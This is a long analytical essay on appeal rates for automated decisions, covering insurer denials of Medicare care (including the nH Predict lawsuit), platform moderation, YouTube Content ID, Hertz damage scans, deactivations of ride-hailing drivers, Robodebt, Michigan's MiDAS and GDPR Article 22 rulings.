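KFF points out that a successful appeal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake. Suppose a hospital requests a nursing-facility stay for a woman with a broken hip but forgets to attach the therapist's notes. Nothing in the file shows that she needs daily therapy, so the insurer refuses. The hospital appeals with the notes attached, and the insurer approves the stay. The first decision was right on the evidence available, and the insurer wasn't trying to save money at her expense.

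This also explains how an audit could find that 13% of denials were wrong while insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that were appealed. An auditor who asks whether a request met the rules may reach a different conclusion from an appeals reviewer who has new documents.

Missing paperwork may excuse the insurer, but if the hospital never sends the notes, the woman with the broken hip still goes without the therapy she needs. And if missing paperwork is behind most of the reversals, the 88.5% of denials that nobody appealed probably include many more cases like hers.

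Careless paperwork also does not easily explain the nursing-facility figures. Hospitals request all three kinds of post-acute care, so if careless paperwork were the cause, insurers should also have reversed most denials for long-term hospitals and rehabilitation, but they reversed fewer than half. Part of the difference may come from stricter admission rules for those two kinds of care, which a patient can fail to meet even when the paperwork is complete.

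NaviHealth's checklist for requests should have reduced the problem. In January 2023, an employee told colleagues that the checklist made it much less likely that anyone would have to go back to the doctor's office for more information. Seventeen months later, insurers were reversing 97% of naviHealth's appealed nursing-facility denials. Either hospitals were still leaving information out of their requests, or naviHealth's reviewers were wrongly denying complete ones.

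An insurer that reverses 19 out of 20 appeals could also phone the hospital for missing information before refusing. But in April 2022 naviHealth told employees who took requests by phone not to guide callers or give them answers. There is a good reason for this, since a caller who knows the right answers can get approval for a patient who doesn't qualify, and the stated goal was to get the right members to the right level of care. Still, a company worried mainly about incomplete requests wouldn't give that instruction.

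Insurers have a financial reason not to look too hard for a solution. In 2022, an average nursing-facility stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, while 30 days of home visits cost about $1,907. If an insurer paid the same prices, sending someone home would save it $12,743. With 18% of patients appealing and 95% of appeals succeeding, it would still save an average of about $10,600 per wrong denial, before the cost of handling appeals or treating anyone who got worse at home.

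### What the companies wrote down

The best evidence on whether anyone acted on the incentive comes from the more than 280,000 pages of documents that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS gave the Senate subcommittee.

UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. Its overall denial rate barely changed over the same period, from 7.3% to 7.6%. Medicare published only the overall rate, so the public figures did not show these increases.

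The company was automating more of its reviews during these years. In April 2021 its staff told an internal committee that tests of the model for sorting requests had led to faster decisions and more denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. If that's correct, the model was fixing mistakes, but only wrongful approvals, which cost the company money. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

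The timing makes it plausible that automation raised the denial rate, but doesn't prove it. UnitedHealthcare was also handing the management of post-acute care to naviHealth, whose first full year in charge was 2022, and a new contractor could refuse more requests even without an algorithm. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide who could enter a facility. It also said that patients had come to prefer recovering at home, partly because of the pandemic. That preference might explain fewer requests for nursing facilities, but not why the company refused a larger share of them.

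People can raise denial rates without software. Humana is a useful comparison because the Senate staff found no clear evidence of how much it used software to deny requests. Its denial rate for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions in which it told reviewers that this care was expensive and suggested ways to explain a refusal to doctors. A senior doctor at Humana had earlier recommended changes to its letter templates that would help it "uphold a denial on appeal".

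In a presentation in May 2019, CVS calculated that denying requests for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million the year before, mostly through refused admissions. In April 2021 it introduced an AI system to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities, expecting to save about $4 million a year. Within seven months it forecast that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years.

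These figures don't separate wrong denials from right ones. An insurer also saves money when it refuses a stay that a patient doesn't need, and doing so is part of its job. The conduct described in two other CVS documents is harder to defend. When the company tested a model designed to approve as many requests as possible, it found that the model threatened profits by approving requests that CVS thought should be denied. Then in March 2022, CVS shelved a plan to require fewer authorizations because it would lose too much in savings.

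UnitedHealthcare's plan to predict appeals is most directly relevant to people who don't appeal. On December 7, 2022, some of its employees met to discuss what AI could do for naviHealth. The Senate staff's summary describes the aim as predicting which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. This seems similar to the earlier example, in which an insurer pays only the half of claimants who would challenge a denial.

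The emails are more ambiguous. The director who organised the work wrote that the goal was "making the correct decision early in the process", so that there would be no appeal and no reversal. The director also wanted to collect better medical information at the start, and to use past appeals to identify cases that might be appealed and "take action earlier". A follow-up meeting in January 2023 opened with the complaint that post-acute care had a high level of appeals and reversals. Much of the discussion was about computer systems. Around 15% of naviHealth's requests still came through UnitedHealthcare's main website, which didn't use the same checklist.

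The flag was meant to mark requests that resembled past appeals, to find out what was causing those appeals and what reviewers could do differently. The meeting ended with the question of how to "change the outcome of the appeal". This could mean approving a valid request the first time or writing a denial that would be upheld on appeal.

Even if the kinder reading is right, many wrong denials could remain. The Senate staff suggest that the company may have wanted to correct the denials likely to be appealed, rather than wrong denials in general. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1,000 requests and 115 of those patients would appeal. If the company flags 100 of the 115 and a reviewer approves them, appeals fall by 87% and the company looks much better in KFF's figures, but 900 requests are still wrongly refused.

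The outcome could be different if past appeals led to a general repair. If most of them came from requests sent through the wrong website, fixing the website would help everyone who used it, including people who would never have appealed. The emails are also consistent with this possibility. They include a proposal and a question for future discussion, but they don't show that UnitedHealthcare built the flag or used it to refuse anyone. They do show that people at UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, had thought of predicting who would object.

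### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, until the period forecast by nH Predict ended, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023, his estate and the estate of another patient, Dale Tetzloff, sued the company on behalf of everyone in the same position.

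The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, and that the company kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. Both figures have become famous, but no court has found that either is correct. UnitedHealth denies the claims about the tool.

Both figures also measure something different from HHS OIG's. BenefitsPRO (2023), a trade publication, explains that the 90% refers to cases that reached a federal administrative law judge. A Medicare Advantage patient appeals first to the insurer, and if it upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Only people who lose there can go to a judge. HHS OIG's 95% and 97% refer to reversals by insurers at the first stage, when supplying a missing document can still get a denial reversed.

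The 0.2% is the share of policyholders who appeal denied claims, while HHS OIG's 18% is the share of refusals to admit someone to a nursing facility that were appealed. Hospitals often help with those appeals, and the patient needs the place immediately. The lawsuit also concerns patients like Lokken, whose insurer stopped paying partway through a stay, and HHS OIG's figures don't cover them. The marketplace figures show that an appeal rate can easily be 18% for one kind of decision and a tiny fraction of that for another.

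Calling the 90% an error rate is wrong in any case, because the appealed denials may not be typical. Even if both allegations were exactly true, the share of all denials that would be overturned if appealed could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

The 97% reversal rate that HHS OIG reported for naviHealth doesn't prove the case against nH Predict either, because it describes the decisions of a company that uses the tool, and UnitedHealthcare says the tool plays no part in admissions. The evidence on length of stay is more specific. The Senate staff found a naviHealth document with a forecast that one patient would need 16.6 days of care, and the patient's lawyer said naviHealth ended coverage on day 17. Potter adds that naviHealth's internal target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the forecast, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, the forecast largely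 determined each decision, even though a person may have signed it.

Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns naviHealth, replies that the tool is a guide. A spokesperson says in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that it helps doctors and families plan for the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. Optum renamed naviHealth Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

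The judge has narrowed the case considerably because federal law overrides several of the families' state-law claims, but he allowed them to argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract and its duty of good faith. The plan documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would decide their claims, but the families say an algorithm did. The case therefore depends on who made the decisions, and the families don't have to show that nH Predict's forecasts were bad.

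The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to 2017. They include records of how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and how naviHealth assessed and paid the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth must also produce any forecasts of what it expected to save on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth, which could be the most revealing documents. It doesn't have to disclose the source code or the data behind the tool.

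The case is still a long way from a verdict. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group accepts that Lokken had the fractures and that someone appealed for him, but denies wrongdoing and argues that the case shouldn't cover other patients. The court has not yet decided whether it will. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until December 31, 2026 to ask for other patients to be included, and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. Those dates may move, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) extended an expert deadline to October and told both sides to propose changes to the remaining deadlines.

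Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit in Kentucky.

### Denials in batches

Cigna's PXDX system, which was used to deny van Terheyden's blood test as part of a batch, handles bills rather than requests for approval. Patients sued over the system in California in July 2023, according to Georgetown Law, and Potter wrote in September 2026 that Cigna was still fighting the case. Cigna says that doctors in its network shouldn't bill patients when it refuses to pay these claims, so in some cases only the doctor had a reason to appeal.

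Cigna's estimate that 5% of people would appeal is some of the clearest evidence that an insurer had considered in advance how many people wouldn't. It doesn't prove that Cigna was counting on the other 95%, because a manager would need such an estimate to decide how many people to hire for the appeals department. But anyone who read it would have known that so few appeals couldn't show whether the list was accurate.

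### Paying a contractor from the savings

Traditional Medicare is now trying something similar to what private plans do. Its WISeR pilot ("Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction") began on January 1, 2026 in six states: New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. Doctors there need prior authorization for a short list of services that Medicare considers vulnerable to fraud or overuse, including skin substitutes for wounds, some pain treatments and implanted nerve stimulators. Technology companies review the requests with the help of AI.

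Under the terms that Medicare published in 2025, these companies earn a share of the spending that their reviews prevent, adjusted for how well they meet quality and service targets. A contractor therefore has an incentive similar to the insurer's. In 2022, doctors and patients appealed 6.4% of prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare. If they appealed wrong denials at that rate and won every time, a contractor that had to return its share after each reversal would still keep its share for about 94% of wrong denials.

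The contractor's incentive is worse than a Medicare Advantage insurer's in one respect, because the contractor doesn't pay for the care a patient needs after a refusal. An insurer that refuses rehabilitation may have to pay when the patient falls and returns to hospital. A contractor that refuses a nerve stimulator faces no such bill, so the quality targets have to discourage it from refusing care that patients need.

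Medicare has a good precedent for the pilot. In 2014, it began testing prior authorization for regular, non-emergency ambulance trips in a few states to see whether it could save money without making care worse or harder to get. KFF reports that the test met its requirements and saved about $650 million over four years, and Medicare extended it nationwide in 2020.

Traditional Medicare also seems to reverse its denials less often than the private plans do. It denied 22.9% of prior authorization requests in 2024, about three times the Medicare Advantage rate, but those requests were for a few services that Medicare chose because people overuse them. In 2022, the last year with comparable figures, it reversed 28.7% of the denials that reached a first appeal. The figure was 26.3% for ambulance trips and 63.9% for medical equipment.

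Since then, Medicare has published appeal figures that combine prior authorization with other payment disputes. Unless it separates the two, outsiders won't be able to calculate even a minimum for the share of the pilot's denials that were wrong.

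## Does the same pattern appear outside health insurance?

Few people contest automated decisions in other fields either, and those who do often win. The main difference is who gains when a wrong decision stands. An insurer keeps the money it would have spent on the treatment it refused, but a social network earns nothing by wrongly deleting a holiday photo.

### Removed posts

In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets people complain when a large platform restricts their post or account and, if that fails, take the case to an independent dispute body. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms decided 45.3 million complaints and wholly or partly reversed the original decision in 17.7 million of them (39.1%).

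The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a lower figure, 30% of 165 million appealed decisions over two years. The longer period may explain the gap, but missing data could also contribute. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints in the half-year and didn't report the outcomes, so Maynard's rate leaves them out. The overall rate would be 28% if Google rejected all of them and 56% if it accepted them all.

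Most people affected by these decisions didn't complain. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined reports from the eight largest social platforms for the same half-year. Together, the platforms reported imposing about 794 million restrictions on their own initiative under their own rules. Maynard's figures show roughly 38 million complaints to these platforms, so the appeal rate was about 5%. It was 6% on TikTok and 0.7% on Snapchat.

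These appeal rates are rough. TikTok counted 259 million restrictions in its report but 169 million in the EU's public database, and using the smaller number would raise its appeal rate to 9%. Excluding advertisements, YouTube counted 30 million in its report but 170,000 in the database.

TikTok also reports that its automated moderation has a precision of 97.6%, meaning that 2.4% of the items it acts against don't break the rules. At that rate, all 259 million restrictions would include about 6.2 million mistakes, but TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Some of these may have been partial reversals or borderline posts that a second moderator judged more leniently. Even so, the precision figure is poor evidence that TikTok's decisions were correct for people who didn't complain.

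Reversal rates vary widely between services. Shein reversed 93.5% of the decisions that people complained about and Amazon 67.1%, perhaps because a second look at a product listing often settles the matter. YouTube reversed only 9.6%. It also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly filing plainly unfounded complaints, about one for every five complaints it decided. Many of the complaints it received may have been unfounded, which would help explain the low reversal rate, but the threat of suspension could also discourage people with a good case.

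Very few users went on to an independent body. Platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints, and users took 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the same half-year. Of the 7,770 disputes those bodies decided, 85.5% went against the platform. The European Commission reports a rate of 52% for disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Different platforms and periods may explain part of the difference. Platforms' failure to cooperate could also contribute. Courthouse News reports that Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, found that platforms often stonewalled. A body that rules for the user whenever a platform doesn't reply would have a high reversal rate without having examined many posts.

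A platform saves money by moderating quickly, but it doesn't profit directly from a wrong removal. It loses a post that might have kept people on the site, and a marketplace loses its commission on a sale. The person who doesn't complain still loses the post, the account or the income from a listing.

### Copyright claims on YouTube

YouTube's Content ID system gives more reason to worry that others profit when people do not challenge automated decisions. Record labels, film studios and other approved rightsholders supply reference recordings, and software compares every uploaded video with them. When the software finds a match, it takes the action the rightsholder chose in advance, usually sending the video's advertising revenue to the rightsholder.

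TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders disputed 12.8 million (0.51%) of that year's claims and won 67.42% of the disputes. Rightsholders chose to earn money from the video in over 90% of all claims.

When an uploader disputes a copyright claim on YouTube, the rightsholder who made the claim has 30 days to release or uphold it before it lapses. If the rightsholder upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal, and the rightsholder then has seven days to drop the claim or file a formal request to remove the video. YouTube holds the advertising money until the dispute ends. Rightsholders therefore also lose if they do not respond, but only after an uploader has disputed the claim.

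This makes the 67% hard to interpret. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 29 disputed claims in which rightsholders approved eight disputes and let the other 21 expire. An expired claim may have been wrong, or the video may have earned too little for the rightsholder to defend the claim.

The second stage, the appeal, also deters people. YouTube reports that uploaders lost about 1.4 million disputes over claims made in the second half of 2023 and appealed only 6% of them. In 2025, uploaders who appealed won 75% of the time. Losing an appeal can mean losing the video and getting a copyright strike, so someone who is nervous or has a weak case has good reason to stop.

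Appeals alone show that at least 0.35% of claims in 2025 failed. In a preliminary draft, Arnórsson and colleagues tested Content ID without relying on anyone to object, by uploading music whose copyright status they knew. The matching software was generally accurate, but the system flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone, often because ownership records were incomplete or unverified. For example, rightsholders don't have to enter a copyright's expiry date.

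That doesn't mean half of all claims are wrong, because the researchers chose the recordings and most real claims may concern current hits. But even if only 1% of the unchallenged claims were wrong, that would be about 25 million, nearly three times as many as uploaders overturned.

The rightsholder gains from those mistakes, whether or not anyone intended them. An uploader whose video has earned 80 cents has little reason to spend time on a dispute, but a company with claims on thousands of such videos can collect a useful sum. YouTube does have one protection for people who never object. When it removes a faulty reference recording, it releases every claim based on it. In one case, a news channel had uploaded public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover, and the system made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own.

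### Damage charges from a scanner

In 2025 the car-rental company Hertz began installing UVeye scanners at American airports. Cameras photograph the car when it leaves and when it returns. Software compares the images, and if it finds new damage, the customer gets a bill.

That June, the car news site The Drive reported that Hertz had charged a customer in Atlanta $440 for a one-inch scuff on a wheel: $250 for the repair, $125 for processing and $65 for administration. Hertz offered $52 off for payment within two days, or $32.50 off within a week. The customer first reached a chatbot, which could flag the case for a person to review later. An answer by email could take up to ten days, by which time both discounts would have expired.

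If objecting takes no effort, then under the appeal rule, losing a $52 discount on a $440 charge should stop only people who put their chances of winning below about 12%. The discount is therefore a fairly weak deterrent by itself. The wait for a person probably matters more, as does the difficulty of proving that a scuff was already there after somebody else has driven the car away.

Hertz says the scanners make charges more precise and transparent, and that more than 97% of the cars scanned had no billable damage. Photographs from before and after a rental could protect a customer from paying for the previous driver's dent. But the 97% figure doesn't show how many of the bills for the remaining cars were wrong, or how many customers disputed them. Hertz has a financial reason to leave a mistaken charge uncorrected if the customer pays it, but that isn't evidence that it makes many mistaken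 charges.

### Drivers locked out by software

Ride-hailing companies can lock a driver out of the app, which they call deactivation. The Economic Hardship Reporting Project's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026) describes the case of Gregory Hardin, who says Uber flagged his account after he logged in from a new iPhone and shut it two weeks after he bought the phone. He sent a long appeal and several emails, but Uber didn't change its decision. Uber says people review every appeal.

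City records show that about 3.5% of the more than 30,000 Chicago drivers deactivated between January 2019 and July 2026 had returned. In Seattle, about 80% of the drivers who appealed with a drivers' union's help got back on the app, according to *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023). This is the figure people usually quote for Seattle, and it comes from *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023), a study of 1,420 cases at the centre where the union helped drivers.

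Chicago's figure includes everyone who was locked out, whether or not they appealed, while Seattle's covers only drivers who got help. Chicago's 3.5% return rate would result if about one in 23 locked-out drivers got help and 80% of those won, as in Seattle. The records don't show how many drivers appealed, so many may also have appealed and lost.

Over half of the Seattle cases concerned minor problems, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy of a document that should have been an original. As with incomplete requests for medical care, the first decision may have followed the rules and still caused someone to lose months of work. Drivers who were reinstated had waited a median of 111 days. Lyft called the study's method flawed because it left out drivers who had used the company's other ways to request a review.

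Figures from New York are even harder to reconcile. The Independent Drivers Guild says more than 4,000 drivers got their accounts back in one year through its appeals process, or 90% of the cases it opened. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* also reports a survey in which 95% of 154 Uber drivers who had appealed, either to Uber or through the guild, were still locked out. The guild suspects some survey responses were fraudulent, and Uber told Work-Bites that it couldn't confirm the guild's figure of 4,000 (*NYC App-Based Drivers*).

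Washington State has gone further than most in giving drivers a way to challenge being locked out. *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The company must tell a locked-out driver how to contact the union's resource centre, where staff interview the driver, collect evidence and ask the company for its reasons. If the two sides can't settle, a panel that includes a neutral outsider decides whether the company had just cause, and can award back pay. Some cases don't qualify, including those of drivers locked out for sexual assault.

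Back pay is the driver's average daily earnings over the previous 12 weeks, multiplied by the number of days locked out, plus 12% interest. A driver who earned $8,400 over those 12 weeks averaged $100 a day, so they would be owed $11,100 before interest for a 111-day lockout. The union has helped over 1,400 drivers return and recovered about $3.5 million, or only about $2,500 per driver. Some lockouts were presumably short, and some drivers may have settled for less or claimed nothing. Union staff used to spend two to three hours per case calculating the loss, much of it copying figures from screenshots. FareShare, software built by Rao and colleagues, can produce a report of the loss in two minutes.

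Back pay works like the penalty in the insurance example. The company never had the wages the driver lost, so paying them is a real loss. Back pay could therefore also protect drivers who never appeal, as long as the company can't predict who will.

Other places have had mixed results. Colorado requires companies to set up appeals and report deactivations periodically, which could supply the totals that are missing elsewhere. New York City passed a law requiring 14 days' notice of deactivation except for egregious misconduct, but a federal judge blocked it in July 2026, a week before it was due to take effect. *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice* (Wiessner, 2026) reports the judge's view that the law would help a small fraction of drivers while interfering with the companies' ability to keep riders safe. In California, which already requires companies to offer appeals,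 a drivers' group sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that it ignores the requirement.

Drivers in Europe have used data protection law to win in court. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers in three linked cases against Uber and Ola. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each suspected fraud by hand, but the court found no proof that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023). The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. Uber was slow to comply, and that October a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

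These rulings were expensive for Uber, but very few drivers brought the cases. TaxiPoint reports four drivers in the case about dismissals, six in the case about access to Uber's data and three in the case against Ola. Another driver whom Uber had locked out on similar grounds would still have had to find out about the ruling and make a claim.

Lyft says that unnecessary deactivations hurt its business, which is plausible because a locked-out driver earns it nothing. But keeping a dangerous driver can lead to an assault and a lawsuit, while wrongly removing a safe one costs little if others are waiting to drive. Lyft therefore has a reason to prefer wrongly removing safe drivers to keeping dangerous ones, even though it doesn't profit from the wrongful removals themselves. By contrast, a company that docks pay by mistake keeps the money if the driver doesn't notice. According to LatestLaws,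 a lower Dutch court had found that Ola used a fully automated system to dock one driver's earnings.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest case of an organisation collecting money from people who didn't successfully challenge its claims. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. It included the expected savings in its budget.

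Software compared the income a person had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, with the annual income employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match, Centrelink asked the person to explain the difference, often several years after the work. When the person didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights of the job and recalculated the benefit. Centrelink then demanded repayment of anything it had paid above the new amount, sometimes with a 10% fee, and could use debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

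An example with invented figures shows the flaw. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then loses the job and correctly receives A$500 for each of the other 13 fortnights. If the employer's report covers the whole year, the software spreads the A$26,000 evenly and assumes she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. On that basis she was due only A$50 a fortnight, so she gets a bill for A$5,850 even though she owes nothing.

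Averaging income gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but people on benefits often have casual or seasonal work. Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch could ask the employer for payslips. The new system left getting them to the recipient, although the law required the government to establish that a debt existed. Failing to reply could therefore create a debt under Robodebt, whereas in health insurance it leaves an existing decision in place.

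Some people challenged these debts and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Carney and other members made similar rulings in later cases. But a ruling at the tribunal's first level settled only that case, and the tribunal didn't publish it. The government could have appealed and got a public decision on the method. Instead it accepted its losses and kept using averaging on everyone else.

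Something similar happened when people went to the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019 over a debt of about A$4,000, and the government then recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide. In a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November 2019, more than four years into the scheme, that her debt was invalid, and the court made orders to that effect.

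A 2017 investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman didn't stop Robodebt either. The Ombudsman pressed for clearer letters and better help but did not resolve whether the scheme was legal. The royal commission that reported in 2023 found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging was inconsistent with social security law. Robodebt therefore can't be explained as an honest mistake that only more appeals could have exposed.

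When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some paid because they believed the letter, and others had their tax refunds taken. The government repaid the money and cancelled the remaining debts, including for people who had never objected. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

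### Michigan's fraud findings

The accusations were more serious in Michigan. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's MiDAS system looked for mismatches in unemployment claims and could find a person guilty of fraud without any staff member examining the case. It sent questions to claimants' online accounts, which many had stopped checking once they found work, and gave them ten days to reply. Not replying could count as an admission. The state then demanded the benefit back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount and 12% interest.

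The state later reviewed its fraud findings, so the error figures don't depend on who appealed. It found that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 that involved a person, or about 70% overall. Some claimants wrongly found to have committed fraud still owed money because they had been overpaid through an honest mistake. The difference between the two groups doesn't prove that staff halved the error rate, since staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

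The state refunded about $21 million, but the refunds came several years after the wrong decisions, too late to keep some people from going bankrupt or losing their homes. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, and the state settled for another $20 million.

### Where silence pays

| Setting | Contested | Changed in the person's favour | Who gains if a wrong decision stands |
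|---|---|---|---|
| Large social platforms in the EU, late 2025 | About 5% | 39% of complaints to all very large platforms | The platform saves on moderation |
| YouTube copyright claims, 2025 | 0.51% | 67% of disputes | The rightsholder gets the advertising money |
| Hertz damage scans | Unknown | Unknown | Hertz keeps the payment |
| Seattle drivers, 2021–2023 | Unknown | About 80% of drivers who got help | The company saves on checks and avoids risk |
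| Chicago drivers, 2019–2026 | Unknown | 3.5% of all deactivated drivers returned | The company saves on checks and avoids risk |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Unknown | No overall appeal rate, but the government later cancelled or refunded the averaged debts | The government kept the money until it lost in court |
| MiDAS, 2013–2015 | Not limited to appeals | About 70% of findings reversed on review | The state kept repayments and penalties |

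Robodebt and MiDAS both produced financial gains and a large number of wrong decisions. In Robodebt, officials also had reason to know the method was unlawful while the money was coming in. On YouTube, rightsholders clearly gain and there is good evidence of wrongful claims, but there is no reliable estimate of how much money goes to the wrong people. Hertz has a financial incentive, but there are no figures on how often its scanners are wrong.

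The cases of removed posts and locked-out drivers mostly involve errors and cheap procedures. The organisation earns almost nothing from these wrong decisions, so making them less profitable would do little. It would have to pay for each mistake, as ride-hailing companies in Washington do when they owe a driver back pay.

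## What rights does the law give?

The drivers who beat Uber in Amsterdam relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Several newer laws also let people have an automated decision reviewed. These laws differ in which decisions they cover, who has to start the review, what the reviewer must be able to do, what the organisation must tell the person, and what a wrong decision costs the organisation.

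### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. This covers the automatic refusal of an online loan application, for example, but not a film recommendation.

Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads it as a ban on certain automated decisions. A company that makes such a decision without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody complains, so the ban also protects people who do not challenge decisions.

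The exceptions remove much of that protection. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The contract and consent exceptions could cover a lot of ordinary business, such as loans and phone plans. When a company relies on either, Article 22(3) requires safeguards, which must include the right to have someone at the company intervene, to give one's side and to contest the decision. These are override rights, which take effect only when someone uses them.

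Article 22 doesn't specify what the reviewer must be able to do, but guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The company must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

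Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation for harm. But both depend on a breach of the GDPR, and a wrong decision isn't necessarily a breach. Suppose a lender relies on a valid exception to Article 22, uses accurate data, and reconsiders any refusal when asked. If it refuses a nurse who would have repaid, it has still complied with Article 22, so its penalty p for that mistake in the earlier insurance model is zero.

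### How a clerk can switch the rule off

Suppose a lender's software rejects 1,000 applications a week, and the lender hires a clerk to look at each rejection for three seconds and click "confirm". This takes the clerk 50 minutes a week and changes none of the outcomes. If the click is enough to make the rejections human decisions, the lender no longer needs an exception to the ban on solely automated decisions, owes nobody a review under Article 22(3), and no longer has to explain the rejections under the rules for automated decisions.

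The guidelines are meant to prevent this. Under them, someone who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement, and the Amsterdam court took a similar view of Uber's staff in Kraków. But an applicant who gets a letter from the credit team can't easily find out whether the team spent three seconds or half an hour on her case, so she doesn't know which rights she has.

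A lender can also separate the software from the decision by buying the score from another company. The Court of Justice considered this arrangement in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information. When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

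If the court had accepted that argument, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not have made a decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. Instead, the court read "decision" broadly. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

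The ruling makes it much harder to escape Article 22 by putting a bank employee at the end of the process. It still leaves several gaps:

- The court didn't say how strongly is "strongly". A bank that refuses 99% of low scorers is clearly covered, but one that refuses 70% of them may not be.
- The duties fall on the agency that made the score. It can correct the score, but it can't grant the loan.
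- SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. When one lender does both jobs, the applicant does have somebody to ask, so the court's main argument is weaker. An employee who always follows the lender's own software would probably fail the test in the guidelines anyway.
- A bank employee may give the score some weight alongside payslips and an interview. A wrong score can then tip the decision against the applicant, but Article 22 doesn't apply, because a person really did decide.

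The last gap is the largest, and courts cannot easily close it while the law covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The applicant still has other GDPR rights, such as the right to see her data and to have mistakes in it corrected.

### What a company has to explain

The Court of Justice considered explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found that CK couldn't afford it. When the Austrian authorities told Dun & Bradstreet to explain the result, it cited trade secrecy.

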